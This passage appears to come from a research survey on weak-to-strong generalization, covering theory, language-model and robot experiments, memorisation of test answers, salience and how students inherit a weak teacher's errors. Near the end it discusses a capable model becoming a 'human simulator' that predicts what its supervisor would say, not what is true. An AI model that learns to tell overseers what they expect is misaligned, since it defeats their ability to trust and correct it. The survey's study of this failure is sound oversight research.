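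These labels look random, but they contain a faint signal that is consistent across examples, and the student's features emphasise it. The theorem also assumes that the correct answer depends on a single direction among those the student's features emphasise most. Real tasks rarely meet this assumption, and Wu and Sahai expect more weak labels to move a real student from one middling accuracy to another. They also expect a student with enough labels to learn to imitate its teacher if the student's features give some emphasis to the teacher's mistakes. This may have happened when AlexNet labelled photographs that contained Gaussian noise. Its student gained nothing, although the labels were about fifty times more accurate than random guesses.

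### Too much training, or too many weak labels

Theoretical results from 2026 are more specific about when the gain disappears. Oliveira and Paquette track the student's error during training in random-feature networks. The error starts at 1, because an untrained student predicts zero. It falls as the student learns the simpler parts of the target, then rises as the student picks up the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited training, it ends at exactly the teacher's error.

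If training stops at the right time, the student's error falls to the order of the teacher's error squared, which is the best possible result. This holds when the target has a single level of complexity and the teacher is large enough to learn it. For standard ReLU networks, it also rests on an approximation that simulations support. When the target mixes simple and complex parts, the improvement can be smaller, because each part has its own best stopping time. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), which analyses convolutional networks, also finds that early stopping helps when data is plentiful. A single stopping rule could therefore suit one task but not another.

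Zeinalpour and Najafi remove nearly every advantage that earlier theories gave the student. In their first model, the teacher and student are both linear, with the same features and training rule, and neither uses early stopping or a penalty on large weights. The student still beats its teacher when the number of weak labels is in a certain range. It learns too little of the signal if there are too few labels and copies the teacher's noise if there are too many. Once there are as many labels as features, it reproduces the teacher exactly.

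The range of weak-label counts over which the student beats its teacher depends on how quickly variance falls across the directions in feature space, ranked from highest variance to lowest. If the variance of the i-th direction falls as 1/i^α with α at most 2, the student does so at any number of weak labels below the number of features. If α is larger, it does so only in part of that range, and that part can be two separate intervals. In a second model, the student has more features than the teacher. Whichever is scarcer, labels or student features, filters out the teacher's errors, and adding more of the other only reduces random error.

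In Dong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the student always improves with more weak labels. Their student has enough labels to determine all its weights, and it filters out errors because its features differ from the teacher's. When the student and teacher have the same features, only a shortage of labels keeps the student from learning the teacher's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even with a large gap between the models.

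A positive PGR alone doesn't establish that weak labels drew out an ability the student already had. The random-feature networks and linear models in these results have no pretraining, and in one case the student isn't even the stronger model. A student can beat its teacher simply because limited data or limited training keeps it from copying every mistake. The CIFAR-100 students of Guo and colleagues, which started from random weights, may have benefited in the same way. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does prove that pretraining can be essential in a different setting.

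### Where the kind of data could enter

Most of the quantities in these theories depend on the particular pair of models and the dataset. Images and text could differ in intrinsic dimension, in how quickly their feature variance falls, or in how often easy and hard patterns occur together, but so could two text datasets, or two image models applied to the same photographs. Researchers can estimate most of these quantities from unlabelled data, as Dong and colleagues did with the faces, so they could choose a pair of image models and a pair of text models with similar values and check whether PGR still differs.

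The type of output could matter more directly. Shrunken predictions do no harm in classification, or in ranking, where only the order counts, but they matter a great deal when the size of the output has to be right. A robot arm that should move ten centimetres but moves only one has failed, even if the direction was right. The quadratic limit on weak teachers is therefore a greater concern for continuous actions and other numerical predictions than for labels, whether the input is text or video.

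Control also violates the misfit theorem's assumption that the student is trained and tested on inputs from the same distribution. A robot student could have a small error in the situations its teacher recorded and a much larger one in the situations its own actions lead to. The theorem's inequality between the student's error, the teacher's error and the misfit would hold for the recorded situations but might not hold for the others.

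## Does richer pretraining explain the differences?

The differences between kinds of data may arise because students beat their teachers when pretraining has already taught them the features the task needs, and text models have had the richest pretraining. If so, modality matters only because there is far more text than, say, recordings of robot arm movements.

If richer pretraining explains the differences, results on photographs of everyday objects should come close to results on text, because image models pretrain on huge collections of such photographs. Gains should be smaller on rarer kinds of picture, such as tissue slides. Students should also do well on speech in widely recorded languages, but gain less on dialects with few recordings and on sounds other than speech. Video models learn much from still images and captions, so a student should correct mistakes about how a scene looks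 more easily than mistakes about the order of events. Results should be worst on robot actions, especially in tasks that depend on precise movement, which web pages and photographs hardly record.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gain will change if pretraining changes and the kind of data stays the same, but not if the kind of data changes and pretraining is equally rich. The second prediction is hard to test, since there is no common scale for the richness of pretraining on text and on video. Researchers have tested the first on language models. (Both predictions concern the student's gain more than PGR, which a higher ceiling can lower.)

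### A student that starts near the right answer

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a version of the hypothesis for a very simple kind of data. Each input is a list of d random numbers, treated as a point in d-dimensional space. The points have a variance of 1 + λ along one dominant direction and 1 along the others. The correct answer depends only on where a point lies along a target direction. Pretraining uses the points without their answers to find the direction in which they vary most. The student starts from there, and training on weak labels then turns that direction step by step.

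This is a good start only if the dominant direction is relevant to the task. The paper measures relevance with an alignment coefficient ρ, which is 1 if the dominant and target directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if the photographs in a collection differ mainly in which animal they show, pretraining on them gives a good start on naming the animal but a poor one on judging whether it is ill.

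The dominant direction also has to stand out clearly enough for pretraining to find it:

λ > √((1 + τ²) / (α(1 − τ²)))

Here α is the number of pretraining examples per dimension, and τ is the minimum cosine similarity required between the student's starting direction and the target, where 1 is a perfect match. If τ is 0.7, λ must exceed about 1.7 with one example per dimension, but only 0.17 with a hundred. A hundred times as much data therefore lets pretraining find structure a tenth as strong. This part of the theory is the most relevant to modality, because fields such as robotics have much less data.

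A student without pretraining starts from a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, that direction is usually within a degree of perpendicular to the target. The tasks in the theorem provide almost no usable training signal from that starting point, so the student learns almost nothing even from correct labels.

Closer to the target there is a region where weak labels pull the student towards the truth. If D is the student's distance from the target, the pull is at least

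μD² − φD

where μ measures how steeply the error falls towards the target and φ limits how far the teacher's mistakes can distort the training signal. The pull is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, it points towards the truth until the student is within 0.2 of it.

The full theorem adds the noise of learning from one example at a time, and predicts improvement followed by a plateau:

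expected D² ≤ s · D₀ + (1 − s) · D∞

D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region. D∞ is the bound's floor, which depends on the teacher's mistakes and the learning rate. The factor s starts at 1 and shrinks with every training step. If D₀ is 0.6 and D∞ is 0.2, the bound is 0.4 when s has fallen to a half and 0.25 when it has fallen to an eighth.

The theorem doesn't show that training on weak labels lets a student overtake its teacher. Weak labels pull the student towards the teacher's direction, and the pull is zero once it gets there. If the teacher's direction lies inside the region, the formula for the pull implies that the teacher's squared distance from the truth is at most φ²/μ². But the floor D∞ is at least 2φ²/μ², so the bound can't show that the student ends up closer to the truth than its teacher. If the teacher's direction lies outside the region, the student does end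 up closer, but it was already closer before training. The weak labels are then needed only to identify which end of the dominant direction is which. They had the same small role in the best method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found.

The paper's simulations are more encouraging. The teacher's direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the target, and a student whose pretraining had an alignment of only 0.4 still surpassed the teacher at a suitable learning rate. With an alignment of 0.1, students failed even when the dominant direction was very strong. The useful region seems to be much wider than the theorem guarantees. For the three functions worked out in the paper, the guarantee covers between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the target, but conditions were favourable at about 50 degrees in one simulation.

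### Hundreds of half-trained language models

The researchers then tested the idea on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. One model of about 1 billion parameters from each family served as the teacher. One task was to predict which of two replies is more helpful, and the other was to predict which is more harmless. Each task had 4,000 examples with correct labels for training, 4,000 for the teacher to label and 4,000 for the test. The results are averages over five random seeds. Training seems to have changed only a linear classifier on top of each checkpoint's frozen features.

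Students failed to beat their teacher at roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, which cover only about 3 percent of pretraining because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. After that, students improved, passed the teacher and levelled off, with a good deal of fluctuation. The pattern was similar for OLMo and for both tasks. The paper calls the change a phase transition, which suggests a sudden jump. But it also describes accuracy as improving progressively, which would fit a steep, smooth rise just as well.

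At the early checkpoints, the student was larger than its teacher but not otherwise stronger. A model with 7 billion parameters that has barely begun pretraining may have no ability for weak labels to draw out, and then correct labels would fail too. The student's performance when trained on correct labels (the ceiling) would show whether this was the problem, but the published curves compare the student only with its teacher. Without the ceiling, they don't show whether the performance gap recovered (PGR) keeps rising as pretraining continues.

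The plateau also has two possible explanations. The paper attributes it to errors in the weak labels, as in the theorem. But the theorem's plateau occurs while one student trains on weak labels, whereas this one occurs across checkpoints, each a separate student. Linear probes trained on correct labels levelled off too, so the features may have stopped improving for these tasks.

Those probes are the most direct evidence about features. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how accurately a linear probe on the last layer picked out the concept, and compared this with the student's accuracy. They used evaluation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, as an alternative predictor. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each predictor accounts for over the first 50 checkpoints.

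| Model and task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe is the better predictor in three of the four cases. It is also better in three by rank correlation, but there the exception is OLMo on harmlessness. But the first 50 checkpoints include the period when nearly everything about a model improves at once, and any two measures that rise together will correlate. The comparison may also be partly circular. If the student is a linear classifier on frozen features, a linear probe is almost the same model trained on better labels. The correlation would then mean that students learn well from weak labels where they would also learn well from correct ones, which doesn't explain why they beat their teachers.

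### Adding pretraining on purpose

Besides having different features, later checkpoints have been trained on more facts, and perhaps on more of the test questions. A better test is to add pretraining to one model deliberately. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama-3.2-3B. One copy of the model was pretrained on another 52 billion tokens of maths text and one was not. Both were then trained on the same 43,500 maths problems, either with full reasoning or with final solutions only. Finally, both went through reinforcement learning with an answer key that was wrong for 70 percent of the problems.

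For each corrupted problem, the answer key contained the model's own most frequent wrong answer, not a random error or a weaker teacher's answer, so the rewards reinforced a mistake the model already tended to make.

Without the extra maths text, neither the model trained on solutions nor the one trained on written-out reasoning improved meaningfully. With it, the first improved modestly and the second much more. This is causal evidence that pretraining helps a model learn from bad supervision. But in two other tests, the extra maths text helped only if the model had also trained on written-out reasoning. In one of these tests, the model had only eight training problems, and in the other, its own majority answer counted as correct.

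Rahman and colleagues also compared existing models. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70 percent of the answers wrong. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen did worse once half the answers were wrong, even though the researchers used a larger Qwen model there than in their main maths and science experiments. Llama models also did worse in maths and science with that many wrong answers. All of these tasks use text, so the differences fit the view that pretraining matters more than modality.

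### Useful features or remembered answers?

Qwen's tolerance of wrong answers in maths may also come from having seen some of the test problems during pretraining. Leaked answers can't help people supervise systems that know things nobody has written down, but useful features learned in pretraining might.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for leakage by giving models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used test. From that part alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer test, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2 percent correctly.

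They then trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, and its MATH-500 score rose noticeably even when the rewards were random or went to a common wrong answer. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The comparison is imperfect because the arithmetic answers earned partial credit for being close. Even so, the results show that a student can improve on a leaked test without learning anything from its supervision. A weak-to-strong experiment could check for this by training a second student on random labels.

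Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3, the model family that both Wen and colleagues and Uzunoğlu and colleagues used for some of their maths students. Memorisation may therefore have contributed to the high PGRs in those experiments. Leaked answers raise both the student's score and the ceiling, but if weak labels are enough to elicit the memorised answers, the student scores close to the ceiling and PGR approaches 1.

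Burns and colleagues' photograph experiment partially controls for leakage, because DINO was pretrained without labels or captions. The DINO students still recovered about half of the gap, so a sizeable gain does not require leakage. CLIP is a poorer control because it was pretrained on captions. Guo and colleagues propose using networks pretrained with ImageNet's labels, which would not control for leakage at all.

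The control is only partial because DINO was pretrained on ImageNet's training photographs. These were collected to illustrate a fixed list of categories, so even without labels they emphasised the distinctions in the test. In the theorem's terms, this probably gave DINO a high alignment with the task. The experiment also can't show how much leakage inflates the results on text, since the image and language students differ in many other ways. A more informative test would compare the same text students on questions written before and after their pretraining data was collected.

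### What pretraining adds for robots

Lin, Arora and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* that robot data is orders of magnitude smaller than the collections of text and images on the internet. Robot policies therefore borrow features from models pretrained on images and text. To study which additional data helps such a policy, the researchers started with 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot and added five other types of data, separately and together. In all, they used about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation and 50 million image-text samples to train 89 policies, which they tested in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

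The generalization tests varied the scene's appearance and introduced new tasks and new instructions. Human video appears twice in the table because it was used in two ways.

| Added data | Effect on generalization |
|---|---|
| Images with text | improved |
| Text descriptions of the target robot's recordings | improved |
| Recordings of other robots | improved |
| Human video with text descriptions | improved |
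| Human video turned into inferred actions | helped only when data from the target robot was scarce |
| The target robot's actions as discrete tokens | no significant benefit, and one version did worse on new tasks |

None of the additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks. The most useful ones all combined pictures with language, while recoding the robot's actions didn't help. Together, the useful types of data raised success on new simulated tasks to 72.6 percent. This fits the hypothesis, because knowledge of objects and instructions from the web carried over to robot control, which has little data of its own.

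The results for precise movement are more surprising, because they seem to contradict the prediction that pretraining helps least with it. After further training on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, the policy trained on all the useful data reliably managed steps such as fastening a cap on a bottle, which policies trained without it often got wrong. But the added data included recordings of other robots, which may explain the difference.

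Lin and colleagues also found that training on robot data alone eroded the model's knowledge of images and language, while training on the other data at the same time preserved it. A student that learns only from a weaker policy's recordings might lose the features that would let it outperform that policy.

The pretraining explanation is speculative, because the study did not test weak teachers or compare a student with the policy that produced its data. The closest evidence is that OpenVLA did better than Octo in Xu and colleagues' unfamiliar scene. OpenVLA builds on a model pretrained on images and text, while Octo learned mainly from robot data, but OpenVLA is also far larger.

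### Gains without pretraining, and differences despite it

Some students outperform their teachers without any pretraining. Random-feature networks can do so in theory, and *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves it for a nonlinear image network with a linear teacher. When data is scarce, the noise the student has memorised may or may not harm its performance, depending on the exact amount of data.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats such results as compatible with its own. It accepts that gains are possible without pretraining under particular conditions, but argues that pretraining makes them reliable in large language models. However, its theorem covers only tasks with no simple linear or quadratic trend, which a randomly initialized model might otherwise detect. The need for pretraining therefore comes partly from the choice of task, so the theorem doesn't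 show that weak-to-strong generalization always requires pretraining.

Some evidence also comes from real language models. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens. The training target at each word combined the actual next word with a teacher's predictions. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and only 30 billion tokens of training raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by about half a percentage point, a relative improvement of 1.3 percent. The same teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting text, and the smallest teacher with 10 billion tokens of training made it worse on every measure.

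The effect is small, and Lu and Liu chose the best mixture separately for each measure, which favours positive results. The teacher's predictions also made up only a fifth of the target in that mixture. The experiment therefore shows that a weaker model's predictions can help a student when mixed with correct data, but not that a student without pretraining can surpass its teacher by learning from weak labels alone.

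Good features can also fail to help, as they did when AlexNet labelled photographs with Gaussian noise. The differences between Burns and colleagues' three text tasks are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the models had the same pretraining. That pretraining may have been more relevant to some tasks than to others, but this can explain the differences only if researchers can measure relevance before they see the PGR. Otherwise, a low PGR would be the only evidence that the right features were missing.

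## Does task salience or the teacher's error pattern explain the differences?

To test the pretraining explanation, researchers need to tell whether a model has the right features for a task before it sees any weak labels. They look for salience, which is how readily the model's existing representations express the concept. If salience explains the gains, a salient task should give a high PGR on any kind of data. The other main candidate is the pattern of the teacher's mistakes, because a student learns some mistakes much more easily than others.

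### Three ways to measure salience

Prompted accuracy is how often a model answers correctly without fine-tuning, given an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples. Burns and colleagues measured it on seven of their language tasks. Most models did poorly, but on many of the tasks the largest ones did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning. Prompted accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt, and leaked test questions probably inflate it. Outside text, it often can't be measured. DINO, for example, can't be prompted because it only turns pictures into features.

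Linear-probe accuracy can be computed for any model with internal features, but it requires correct labels and depends on which layer the probe reads. In the photograph experiment it is also not independent of PGR, because the ceiling models were themselves linear probes trained on correct labels. The ViT-B/8 had the higher probe accuracy and the lower PGR, so if probe accuracy measures salience, the more salient task had the lower PGR.

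The remaining measure of salience is how easily fine-tuning elicits the concept, counted in examples, training steps or change in the weights. Burns and colleagues suggest that a salient concept shouldn't require much change to the model. But the number of steps also depends on the learning rate, and comparing changes in weights means little when the models have different architectures.

None of these gives a common scale for different kinds of data. A probe that scores 72 percent on balanced two-class questions is 22 points above guessing, and one that scores 63.7 percent on 1,000 classes is almost 64 points above. This doesn't mean that objects are three times as salient to DINO as ethics is to a language model.

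The measures can also give different results for the same model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which of two poems was better, where "better" secretly meant mentioning the sun. The paper's method, which elicits answers without labels, did no better than guessing. A linear probe could presumably have detected the word "sun" easily, and a few weak labels might have pointed the model to it. Low prompted accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean low PGR.

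### Robots that encode a target and reach for another

Robot policies show the opposite disagreement. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) told policies to pick up a different object from the one that usually went with a scene, and changed nothing else. In simulation, four policies went for the usual object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13 percent. Yet linear probes on two of those policies identified the requested object almost perfectly. The requested object is therefore highly salient by the probe measure, but it has little effect on what the robot does.

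The probes use the features of the instruction, which names the object, so their result is less surprising than it sounds. This is also a good reason not to use probe accuracy to measure salience in control.

The policies do respond to language on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks that share one scene and differ only in what the robot should do. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success from about 98 percent to between 4 and 12 percent. The policies seem to rely on the scene unless their training made the instruction necessary. The study involves no weak teacher, so it doesn't show whether salience predicts how much a robot student gains.

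### When another feature is more salient

Salience is also relative, because a model may represent the right concept well and an irrelevant one even better. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, after adding an irrelevant cue to one of the two at random. When the cue was a note that some character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a change of tense. In another test, the model judged whether political statements were true, and nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

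Canavan and colleagues infer which feature is more salient from the same failures that salience is supposed to explain, so their account describes those failures more than it predicts them. They also didn't test weak-to-strong training, since their methods used either no labels or correct labels from an easier task. A weak teacher's labels could help by ruling out the irrelevant feature, but not if the teacher relies on that feature too.

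There is a hint of the same thing in reinforcement learning. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that feature salience affects how an agent's goals generalise, and suggests that much longer training might weaken the effect.

### Raising salience on purpose

A better test is to change the salience of a task and see whether the gain changes. Burns and colleagues did this for reward modelling, where students normally recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, then trained it on the weak labels as usual. The text included the replies that people had ranked worst but not the rankings, so the student couldn't learn people's preferences from the first step. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the improvement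 doesn't come only from comparing a better student with an old ceiling. PGR also improved when the teacher had the extra training.

They also ran an experiment with linear probes, on a subset of the language benchmarks:

| What they did to the strong model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
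| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's features and closed 60 percent of the performance gap between the probe and full fine-tuning. This suggests that, after weak training, a student's features may contain more information about the correct answers than its own answers show.

The reward-modelling experiment is nevertheless the better test of whether salience causes the gain. The researchers intervened on salience before introducing the weak labels, without using any preference labels, and measured PGR as the outcome. In the probe experiment, the weak labels were the intervention and salience was the outcome, so it shows that weak training raises salience but not whether salience makes weak training work. The 78 percent also cannot be used as a weak-to-strong score, because the final probe depends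 on correct labels.

The reward-modelling test doesn't measure salience directly, so the extra text may have helped in some other way, such as by getting the model used to the format. People or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the student may have learned from them what good replies look like. Even with the extra 10 to 20 points, reward modelling remains well below the best results on the language benchmarks.

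### How much of the teacher the student copies

To see whether students copy their teachers' mistakes, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and teacher give the same answer. Suppose the teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The student gives the same answer on 66 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 that the teacher got wrong, so agreement is 84 percent. The student is right on the 66 and on the other 12 that the teacher got wrong, so its accuracy is 78 percent. A student that shared none of the teacher's mistakes could agree with it on at most 70 questions, so any agreement above the teacher's accuracy means the two share some mistakes. Under naive fine-tuning, agreement was often clearly above the teacher's accuracy, on all three text tasks and at all model sizes.

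A student can share a teacher's mistake without copying it, because the same question may mislead both independently. To separate the two cases, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but the ceiling model got right. Across 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks, students trained with the confidence loss answered 71.9 percent of these questions correctly. On the other 28 percent, they gave the teacher's wrong answer, although the same model could have learned the right one.

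Goel and colleagues also found that students correctly answered 42.2 percent of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. They attribute this to knowledge that only the teacher had. Some of it must be luck, though, because two training runs of the same model will differ on questions that it is about as likely to get right as wrong.

The student picks up the teacher's mistakes over the course of training. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. The student hadn't yet seen any question twice, so it can't have been memorising individual labels and must have been learning the teacher's error pattern. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy against the correct labels peaked gave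 a PGR about 10 points higher than stopping when the student best fit held-out weak labels, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate and the training rewarded imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's errors may be hard for another to fit, at least when there isn't much data. The confidence loss further reduced the students' agreement with the teacher, mainly on questions the teacher got wrong.

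### Equal accuracy, different errors

If students gain by failing to copy their teachers' mistakes, the gain should depend on how easy those mistakes are to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by comparing sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples.

In a small synthetic test by Burns and colleagues, students overcame random errors but not reproducible ones. Teacher and student were linear classifiers on features that a language model had computed for science questions. The teacher could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce its teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because it had removed the random errors and kept the reproducible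 ones.

They then ran a similar test on the language benchmarks. Each set of labels was as accurate as a real weak teacher's, but depending on the set, the errors fell on random questions, the longest, the shortest, those the ceiling model was least sure of, or those it most confidently got right. PGR varied greatly between these sets. Students quickly learned to get the longest questions wrong, because length is an easy rule to pick up. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

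In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues made the teacher trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

Invented errors like these can show that the error pattern matters, but not which pattern real supervisors have. Presumably, people label easy cases correctly and hard ones badly. If so, removing every mislabeled example would leave the student with mostly easy ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on only easy chess puzzles, with correct labels. The models improved on the average puzzle but did no better on the hardest ones than without training.

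### A misleading background

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tests image models using errors that the teacher makes on its own. In Waterbirds, one of its four datasets, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Only 5 percent of the pictures break this pattern, and a teacher trained on the dataset learns to rely on the background. Liu and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and varied the share of these exceptions among the pictures it labelled for the student.

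On all four datasets, the student gained most when that share was about the same as in the teacher's own training data, and less as it approached one half. One would expect balanced data to help, since the background is then no guide to the bird. Their theory, which extends the one by Dong and colleagues, explains why it can hurt. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, it adds this much to their squared errors:

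teacher: c · (share in test − share in teacher's training data)²

student: c · (share in weakly labelled data − share in teacher's training data)²

The constant c is larger when the two groups of pictures are more distinct. Suppose the rule-breaking share is 0.4 in the teacher's training data, 0.5 in the test and 0.1 in the pictures the teacher labels. The background adds 0.01c to the teacher's error and 0.09c to the student's. The teacher's background errors largely cancel out on the mix of pictures it trained on, but on a different mix they go in the same direction, so the student learns them and more weak labels don't help. If c is large enough, the student does worse than its teacher even with unlimited labels.

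Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the pictures it was most confident about, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels better. This second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

### Must a capable student end up imitating its teacher?

The fear behind these experiments is that a very capable student will learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. AI alignment theorists call such a model a human simulator. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, argues that this might be unavoidable. A strong enough student can represent anything its teacher can, including the teacher itself. Nothing predicts the teacher's labels better than a copy of the teacher, because the copy also reproduces the teacher's errors. With enough labels, the student will therefore settle on the copy and lose its gain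 over the teacher.

The post also gives a reason why a student that is stronger than its teacher may still be unable to imitate it. A teacher might be undecided between two theories, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If it labels each flip separately, its labels look like the flips of a fair coin. A student that knows only the same two theories can't reproduce these labels, because it has no theory of a fair coin. Similarly, emulators of old games consoles need much more computing power than the consoles had. A student must therefore be far stronger than its teacher before imitation is guaranteed.

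Theory suggests two other reasons why a student may not repeat its teacher's mistakes. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student learns only the mistakes that its own main features can express, so a student with fixed features may never become a copy of its teacher, however many labels it gets. Random errors are harmless for a different reason. If 30 percent of the labels are wrong at random, a student that matches the labels' probabilities perfectly gives the correct answer a probability of 70 percent, so it is always right when it picks the more likely answer.

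Training can also stop before the student learns the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that, in its setting with plentiful data, a student that stops early predicts the correct label for every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. But the result depends on stopping in time. In the networks that Oliveira and Paquette analyse, the stopping time also affects whether the student improves on its teacher.

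The argument holds when the errors are predictable, the student can express them and training goes on long enough. Today's experiments often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, which is why students improve on their teachers. It is much less clear that human supervision of a very capable model would fail to meet them, because pretraining text contains many human mistakes but few of the mistakes a particular small model makes. The finding that larger students copy less may therefore not carry over to human teachers, as Burns and colleagues warn. The post adds that text written by the weak model would make copying easier if it got into the student's pretraining data.

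The post proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels by giving each new one less weight. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, even a million labels would count for less than two full-weight labels. The post describes the formal details as rough. A cap would also limit what the student can learn from correct labels, and it isn't obvious how to choose the cap without knowing how good the teacher is.

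### Why the more accurate teacher may be the worse one

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, apply the same reasoning to the choice between teachers. Take a student that fits a linear function to fixed features by least squares. Its teacher's squared error has a part a that the student's features can express and a part b that they can't. The student inherits a and filters out b. If c is the error it would make even with correct labels, then

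teacher's error = a + b

student's error = a + c

Suppose that c is 0.5, one teacher has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 3 and b = 0. The second teacher is more accurate, with an error of 3 against 5, but its student has an error of 3.5, compared with 1.5 for the first teacher's student. PGR is 78 percent with the first teacher and −20 percent with the second. In an example from the paper, teachers with an average error of 5 produce a student error of 3 or 6, depending only on which part of the teachers' error is large.

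Li and Cai predict what a student inherits by passing each teacher's errors through the student's learning rule. Those errors are unknown without correct labels, which no amount of unlabelled data can replace. To show this, Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the students' predictions are identical and only the truth differs. The first teacher's student is worse than its teacher by 1 in one case and better by 3 in the other. Some correct labels are enough to choose between teachers, and the number required grows with the number of teachers rather than the number of features.

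Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data. In one of them, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real teachers' errors differ in this way. On real images, accuracy has been a decent guide to a teacher's value. When five classifiers taught CLIP about clipart, the CLIP student with a linear probe trained on probabilities did better with each more accurate teacher. Li and Cai's theory assumes squared error and a linear student, so it doesn't directly cover fine-tuning a whole language model.

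Goel and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a test on real models. They measured how similar a teacher and an untrained student are, with a score that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their teacher, with a correlation of −0.85. Similarity here means how much two models agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 percent of them by chance. If they agree on 91 percent, they have 9 of the 18 possible points above chance, so their similarity is 0.5. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of single answers.

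Most of that correlation seems to come from differences in accuracy. Goel and colleagues measured improvement from the student's own starting point, which was on average 4.1 points below the teacher. A student that starts far behind will disagree with its teacher more and have more to gain. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12 percent of the remaining variation, compared with 72 percent for the original correlation. The remaining relationship is still useful because similarity can be measured before training, but it is too weak to predict the result for any particular pair of models.

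### Salience, errors or modality?

| Possible explanation | Most direct evidence | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | extra training on the text of replies | PGR up by 10 to 20 points | text |
| Error pattern | making the teacher's answers trivial to copy | PGR down from about 0.2 to 0.002 | text |
| Error pattern | changing the mix of pictures that a fixed teacher labels | gain shrinks as the mixes diverge | images |
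| Modality | naive results on language benchmarks and photographs | ranges overlap | text and images |

The teacher's error pattern has the best support, because researchers have changed it while holding the accuracy of the labels fixed. Random and consistent errors also had different effects in several kinds of data. Students averaged out random errors in text labels and in damaged transcripts of TED talks, but they copied consistent ones, such as a speech recogniser's recurring mistakes. A robot student likewise lost much of its teacher's jitter once it received several proposals for each moment. Whether the errors are consistent therefore seems to be a better predictor of what a student will learn than whether the data is text, sound or movement.

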